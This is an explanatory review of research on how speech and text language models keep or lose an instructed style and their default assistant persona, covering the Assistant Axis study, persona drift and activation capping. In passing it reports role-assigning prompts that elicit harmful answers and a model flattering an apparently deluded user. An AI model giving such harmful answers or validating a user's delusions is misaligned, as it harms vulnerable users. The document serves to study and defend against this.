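GPT-4o sounded sad in 39% of first replies when the instruction was in the system message and 78% when it came from the user. It used an Indian accent in 50% and 100% of first replies, and in 6% and 97% of fourth replies. GPT-4o mini never used the accent in its first reply when the system message asked for it, but used it 89% of the time when the user asked. Step-Audio was a partial exception. It scored lower in the first reply with the instruction in the system message than with it in the user's message,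 both for fast speech (79% against 89%) and slow speech (50% against 81%), but higher by the fourth reply (73% against 62% for fast, 50% against 42% for slow). A score of 50% for slow speech is no better than a model would get by ignoring the instruction. For the Indian accent, the position of the instruction made almost no difference to Step-Audio.

These models therefore responded more to a user's request than to a developer's description of how the assistant should sound. This is probably a bigger problem than the fading for a company that relies on the system message to give its assistant a distinctive manner, because the style is often missing from the start. OpenAI tells developers to set GPT-Live's tone and pace in the system message, but Lin and colleagues did not test that model.

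### Losing an instruction and losing an identity

It is doubtful that style amnesia counts as a loss of identity. A model that is asked to sound sad and stops after one reply has done a task badly, but it has not become someone else, just as an actor who lets an accent slip is still the same person. The model may even be returning to the assistant's own manner of speaking.

The objection is largely right about styles that a user requests. If a model only continued the conversation so far, each sad reply would make the next one more likely to be sad, just as each frame in a stranger's voice makes more of that voice likely. GPT-4o mini instead went from 85% to 32% in a single turn. Assuming its first reply stayed in the context as sound, something outweighed both the instruction and that example, most likely the cheerful or neutral manner the model learned in post-training.

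*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026) provides more direct evidence of a return to the default style, though in text. The researchers gave three models the same 100 scripts of 100 user messages, with a system prompt for a sarcastic style, one for a cold style, or neither. A language model rated every reply on seven-point scales, and the researchers measured how far each styled reply was from the same model's ordinary reply to the same message. Between the early and late parts of the conversations, the average distance for sarcasm fell from 2.78 to 1.16 in DeepSeek-V3 and from 2.84 to 1.12 in GPT-4o mini, but only from 3.80 to 3.65 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cold style also moved towards the default in every model, though less.

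Speech models might also drift out of a sad style because they match the tone of the person they are talking to. The simulated user spoke through a synthesiser, and Lin and colleagues do not mention giving it any particular emotion, so it may have sounded relaxed. Repeating the test with sad, angry and cheerful users would distinguish matching from a trained default. A default should bring the model back to the same manner each time, while matching would move it towards the user's. Evidence of matching would count much more against the idea of a stable identity.

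The objection is weaker where the instruction is the only source of the assistant's character, as in PersonaPlex. Many companies similarly build their assistants by prompting someone else's model. A bank might prompt its assistant to be calm and slow, only for it to become as brisk and cheerful as the underlying model by the fourth reply. The assistant has then lost part of the identity the prompt gave it, though the same lapse can be evidence that the identity the model learned in training is stable.

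To test whether a trained style is stable, researchers would have to leave the style unspecified and watch for drift. The nearest evidence is that the models kept a happy tone and mostly kept a North American accent over four turns, but they were instructed to do so, and four turns is short. The speed and volume conversations would be a better source because they left emotion and accent unspecified. However, Lin and colleagues report these only as one overall distribution per model, which would hide a gradual change from the first reply to the fourth. Breaking the figures down by turn would need no new recordings.

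## The Assistant Axis, a comparison with text base and chat models

Researchers have only partly tested the personas of speech models, mainly through refusals and prompted roles, but they have gone further with text models. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) located the default assistant in the internal activity of three chat models and tracked how far the models moved away from it in conversation. They also compared a chat model with its base version, which helps show whether post-training creates the assistant or selects a character that pretraining had already made available.

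### The view that a chat model plays a character

The idea behind the study is slightly older than ChatGPT. In September 2022, Janus argued in the post *Simulators* that a model like GPT is a simulator, and compared it to the laws of physics. Those laws govern both a person with plans and a falling rock, but have no plans themselves. Similarly, a language model can produce text by characters with different goals, and those goals belong to the characters rather than to the model.

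Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, developed the idea with a game of 20 questions. A model that agrees to think of an object keeps its answers consistent but never picks an object, so many remain possible. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different one that also fits. They think a base model likewise keeps a weighted set of possible characters and narrows it as the conversation goes on, and they conclude that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM". A base speech model does much the same with speakers.

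They limit this claim to base models, and chat models behave differently when asked who they are. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen 3 32B consistently identifies itself as an AI assistant, even when a system prompt tells it to be a debugger or an economist. Post-training has therefore made one character far more probable than the rest, but that character could be a strong default or something more permanent.

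In a 2025 version of the view, the writer nostalgebraist argues that post-training never fully defines the assistant. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarizes the idea this way: the model fills the gaps with patterns from pretraining and from disparate examples of how assistants behave. If so, the character should be least stable on the subjects its training covered least, probably including its own nature.

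### The case that the character is more than a role

In an online debate quoted in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that "Claude doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant." The distinction may be that an actor who plays Hamlet has beliefs and aims apart from Hamlet's, whereas a chat model may have none apart from the assistant's. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users talk to a "quasi-agent" that has something like beliefs and desires and exists within the memory of one conversation.

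Jack Lindsey, a co-author of the Assistant Axis study, replied to Chalmers by asking what makes the assistant different from other characters. A chat model can also continue the user's side of a transcript, or a transcript in which John F. Kennedy answers questions. It seems odd to say that the model realizes Kennedy, but if it is only playing him, Chalmers needs to explain why it isn't only playing the assistant too.

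An experiment described by Marks and colleagues partly answers this and is probably the best evidence that training produces more than a role. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the user would give the model a probability puzzle, which it likes. If it landed tails, the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water, which it dislikes. To continue the message, the model had to predict how the coin landed. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas the base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. The effect held across many variants of the message.

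Here the assistant's preferences changed what the model predicted for somebody else, whereas an ordinary role would affect only its own character's lines. One of several explanations Marks and colleagues suggest is "persona leakage", in which post-training makes the assistant's traits more likely in everything the model writes. The assistant would then still be a character, but its traits would also affect how the model writes all the others.

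In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) take a middle position. They reserve the word "persona" for a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that can be recognised across conversations. The helpful assistant qualifies. The malicious character that appears after training on insecure code also qualifies, because it returns without anyone asking for it. Many characters that a model plays only briefly may not qualify.

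Evidence also suggests that the assistant shares many of its internal mechanisms with other characters. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) derived a direction in a model's internal activity from the assistant's preferences between tasks. Pushing the activity along that direction for one task and against it for the other moved the probability of choosing the first task from about 5% to about 95%, averaged over six personas. The model seems to represent the assistant's preferences in the same way as an evil character's, though the assistant's may be unusually persistent.

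### How the study found the axis

Lu and colleagues studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each model, they proceeded in five steps.

1. They wrote 275 roles with the help of another model, from reviewer and engineer to ghost and trickster. Each role had five system prompts. Combining these with 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, gave 1,200 responses per role. They collected a further set of responses to the same questions from the model as itself.
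2. A second model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers dropped the failures and kept full and partial performances apart, so one role could yield two sets of responses.
3. They recorded the model's activations, the vectors of numbers with which each layer represents each token. They averaged these over all the tokens in a set of responses, usually at a middle layer. Averaging removes most of what is specific to one question or sentence and leaves what the responses in a role have in common.
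4. They applied principal component analysis to the resulting vectors, between 377 and 463 per model. This method finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on.
5. They computed the Assistant Axis itself, as the difference between the default assistant and the average role:

v = a<sub>default</sub> − (1/N) Σ<sub>r</sub> a<sub>r</sub>

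Here a<sub>default</sub> is the average activation when the model answers as itself, and a<sub>r</sub> is the average for the r-th of the N fully played roles. The projection of an activation onto v measures how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

It took only 4 components to account for 70% of the variation among roles in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first component was almost the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and bohemians at one end and evaluators, analysts and consultants at the other.

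The default assistant lay 3% of the range from the professional end of this component. On the other leading components it was fairly average, between 27% and 50% of the range from the nearer end. The researchers computed the components from the roles alone, so nothing in the method forced the default assistant to one end. The axis v separates the assistant from other roles by construction, but at the middle layers its cosine similarity to the first component is above 0.71.

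The axis is a simplification. All the components together explain only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, and much of the rest presumably reflects what the text is about. Lu and colleagues also doubt that a single linear direction can capture the whole assistant. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar axis only as a measuring scale, without treating it as the unique direction of the assistant.

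### What the base model already contains

The base version of Gemma 2 27B is public, so Lu and colleagues could repeat the analysis on it. They recorded its activations as it processed the responses that the chat version had written, rather than having it play the roles itself. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 to those of the chat version. For the vectors of individual roles, the similarity was above 0.99 in every case. The default assistant again lay at one end of the first component.

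Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine similarity near zero, so the match between the components is not a coincidence. The 0.99 similarity for single roles is weaker evidence, because averages over long texts tend to share a large common part, and two different roles in the same model might also score high. Principal component analysis removes the common part first, which makes the components a better test.

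Even so, both networks processed the same words, so the result shows only that the base model distinguishes these characters much as the chat model does when reading them. It does not show whether the base model would write them equally well, or how often the assistant would appear if the base model generated text without being assigned a character. The speech benchmark SALMon has the same limitation for voices.

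In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues had base models write text. They took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions, adding a multiple of the axis to the activations as the models wrote. They began each text with a phrase such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as" and collected 400 completions per phrase at each steering strength.

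Steering towards the assistant produced more speakers who were therapists, consultants or other supportive professionals, and far fewer with a spiritual or religious purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. So the direction already corresponded to a type of helpful human before post-training. Lu and colleagues infer that the assistant mainly inherits from such people and acquires other associations, including being an AI, in post-training. The steering results are better evidence for inheritance than the matching components, because the direction changed what the base models wrote.

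Steering the chat models away from the assistant removed what post-training had added. The researchers chose 50 roles that the models usually play while still calling themselves an AI. With moderate steering, Qwen often presented itself as a human with a life history, such as an economist born in São Paulo. Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, and Llama took on both human and nonhuman ones. With very strong steering, the models tended towards mystical, theatrical prose. At moderate strengths, at least, another coherent character replaced the assistant, as the default view predicts.

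### Which conversations cause drift

Steering requires access to the network, so Lu and colleagues also studied the effect of conversation alone. Three other models alternated as the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The chat models had no system prompt, and the simulated users did not try to provoke bad behaviour by assigning them a role.

The models stayed close to the assistant in conversations about coding and, with some exceptions in Gemma, about writing. They moved well away from it when the user was working through emotional problems or discussing the nature of AI. This happened in all three models and with all three simulated users. The type of message mattered too:

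| Messages that kept the model near the assistant | Messages that moved it away |
|---|---|
| Tasks with clear limits, such as writing a checklist | Pressure to reflect on its own processes |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe what its experience is like |
| Editing and refining a text | Requests to write in a particular author's voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Disclosures by an emotionally vulnerable user |

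The model's position on the axis seems to depend largely on the latest user message, rather than on the gradual slide that the word "drift" suggests. The researchers converted 15,000 user messages into vectors that represent their meaning and used these to predict the model's next position. The latest message alone explained 53 to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

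Both results would follow if the model mostly responded to the latest message. Suppose its position is p<sub>t</sub> = f(m<sub>t</sub>), where m<sub>t</sub> is the message in turn t. The change is then f(m<sub>t</sub>) − f(m<sub>t−1</sub>), which also depends on the previous message, so the latest one predicts it poorly. A long emotional conversation would keep the model away from the assistant because each message has that effect on its own, without any build-up.

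However, users also write their messages in response to what came before, so the analysis does not rule out a build-up over earlier turns. A direct test would be to send a message from turn 15 at the start of a new conversation. If the model's position on the axis were the same, the earlier 14 turns would have made no difference.

In one of the study's examples, a prompt moved Qwen out of the assistant's range and into a character willing to give unethical advice. When the user then asked for ordinary explanations, the model gradually returned to that range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence of an attractor, a state the model tends to return to. But the user had started asking for the kind of help assistants give, so the model may only have been following the conversation.

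#### Long coding sessions

Coding may be less safe than 15-turn conversations suggest. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, some with more than 1,000 user turns. They copied the context at various points and used each copy to ask the model unrelated questions, such as which programming language it liked best. A fresh model tends to say it has no preferences, but after a long session the same model may answer "Python".

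A judge model rated the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). Of 23 models compared on one session, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after meaningless filler of the same length. The drop often appeared at the earliest point measured and then persisted, even when the software had compressed the conversation in between. Nearly all of the models tested were restored by inserting one short exchange that reminded the model of its identity and showed the expected style of answer.

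These findings qualify the result for coding, but they concern a milder change. A model that says it likes Python has not become harmful, and some users would prefer it. Ding and colleagues define drift as a change in how a model responds and do not assume that any underlying persona has changed. Excerpts from an unrelated session had about the same effect, so the cause seems to be realistic working material in general rather than a relationship that developed with one user.

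### Limiting the activations

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent drift with a method called activation capping. It sets a limit τ on the axis and corrects the activation h only when the projection falls below it:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v has a length of 1. If τ is 10 and the projection is 4, the formula adds 6v, which raises the projection to 10. A projection of 15 stays as it is. The correction was applied to every token, in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

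The researchers chose a limit close to the assistant's average position, so capping probably also makes small changes to many ordinary answers. To measure the benefit, they used 1,100 prompts that assign the model a character to elicit harmful answers. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful answers 65 to 89% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same questions without a character. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama.

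Scores on standard tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and a few improved slightly. But the researchers chose the layers and the limit by comparing results on these same tests, which tends to make the chosen setting look a little better than it is. They also did not test creative writing or harmless role-play, where holding the model to one character seems most likely to do damage.

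A 60% reduction from a success rate of 65 to 89% still leaves 26 to 36% of attacks successful, many times the rate without a character. Capping keeps the model near the assistant on only one axis, so it presumably does little against changes in other directions.

*Social Priors* (2026) later found that fine-tuning on descriptions of AI users moved Qwen 3 32B away from the assistant along the axis. Capping that movement did not affect how much the models endorsed the claims of the world they had been trained on. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that caps calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages.

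### Whether the tie is loose

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant. The best support comes from conversations in which nobody was attacking the model. In one, a simulated user came to believe they were discovering a new kind of mind, and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it responded more cautiously. Such a lapse is most likely to harm lonely or deluded users, who may also be the most likely to cause it.

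These transcripts are convincing because readers can see the failure in them. The measurements are harder to interpret, since distance along the axis is not the same as a loss of persona. A good assistant should sound different when talking to a grieving person than when fixing code, and it could move along the axis without changing its values. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives many more harmful answers. When Lu and colleagues used a model's position after one message to predict its rate of harmful answers to the next, the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for only 15 to 27% of the variation.

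"Loosely" also needs a comparison, and the obvious one is with a base model whose prompt introduces a helpful assistant and gives a few sample exchanges. Shanahan and colleagues describe the simplest dialogue agents this way. If the base model drifted much further than the chat model in the same conversations, post-training would have a stronger effect than the study suggests. "Loosely" would be fair if both drifted equally far. The experiment seems feasible because Gemma's base and chat versions are public and the axis works in both.

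The choice of models also limits the conclusion. All three are open, non-reasoning models of moderate size, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that none is a frontier model. Ding and colleagues found drift in frontier models, but only in how they answered.

The evidence is consistent with these three models having a default Assistant persona that is stable during ordinary work, shifts in some emotional and philosophical conversations, and can return when the subject changes. The persona is less stable than a developer would want for a companion app, though it is not unstable in general.

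### What is different in speech

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the same analysis of a speech model, so any comparison between text and speech has to rely on indirect evidence.

An outside program can check a model's voice more easily than its persona. OpenAI's classifier could compare GPT-4o's voice with a preset because a voice should stay recognisable whatever the model says. Personas have no equivalent of the speaker labels used to train voice classifiers, and a model should express the same persona differently in different situations.

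The closest substitute for speaker similarity is to ask the same questions repeatedly. *SPASM* (2026) puts fixed questions to a simulated person, for example about what motivates them, and measures drift as

drift<sub>t</sub> = 1 − cos(e(r<sub>t</sub>), e(r<sub>0</sub>))

where r<sub>0</sub> is the answer before the conversation, r<sub>t</sub> is the answer at time t, and e turns each into a vector representing its meaning. The formula is almost the one for voices, but a low similarity is harder to interpret. A person can give two quite different answers to such a question and still be the same person, while a changed character can repeat an old answer. Judge models are not a simple solution either. When Ding and colleagues compared judges, agreement was only moderate (0.42, where 1 is perfect). An axis avoids the need for a judge, but it requires access to the model's activations.

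The user also influences text and speech models differently. A text model receives the user's words, and the axis study suggests that what the user asks for strongly affects persona drift. A speech model also receives a continuous sample of the user's voice, which is one of the main causes of voice drift. Designers can keep that sample away from the part of the model that produces the assistant's voice, as NVIDIA did in VoiceChat. They can't remove the corresponding cause of persona drift, because the part that writes the answers needs the user's words to hold a conversation.

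Speech could make persona drift worse, because distress is audible even when the words are neutral. Researchers could test this by recording the same practical question in a calm voice and a tearful one and comparing the model's position on the axis. If the tearful version moved the model further from the assistant persona, spoken conversations would carry a risk that transcript tests would miss.

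Much of a speech model's persona comes from text training, as with Qwen3-Omni's Thinker and probably GPT-4o's refusals, so the text results probably apply to some extent. Later speech training can still change what the model inherited, as PersonaPlex's loss of refusals shows.

Qwen3-Omni would be a good model for the missing study because its weights are public and its Thinker produces ordinary text. Researchers could compute the axis from typed questions, then ask the same questions aloud and check whether the default assistant and the 275 roles keep their positions. They could also run long spoken conversations about coding and about emotional problems, and record the position on the axis and the speaker similarity at every turn.

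The method could also be applied to the voice. A model that can clone voices would read the same sentences in 275 voices instead of playing 275 roles, and researchers would check whether the preset voice lies at one end of the main component, as the assistant does among characters. There is less reason to expect this of the voice, because the assistant resembles a type of person common in the training data, while a preset voice belongs to one speaker and may be quite average in pitch and timbre. If the preset voice does not lie at one end, post-training might have to set it by other means, such as a speaker label, even if it selects the persona from a direction already present in the pretrained model.
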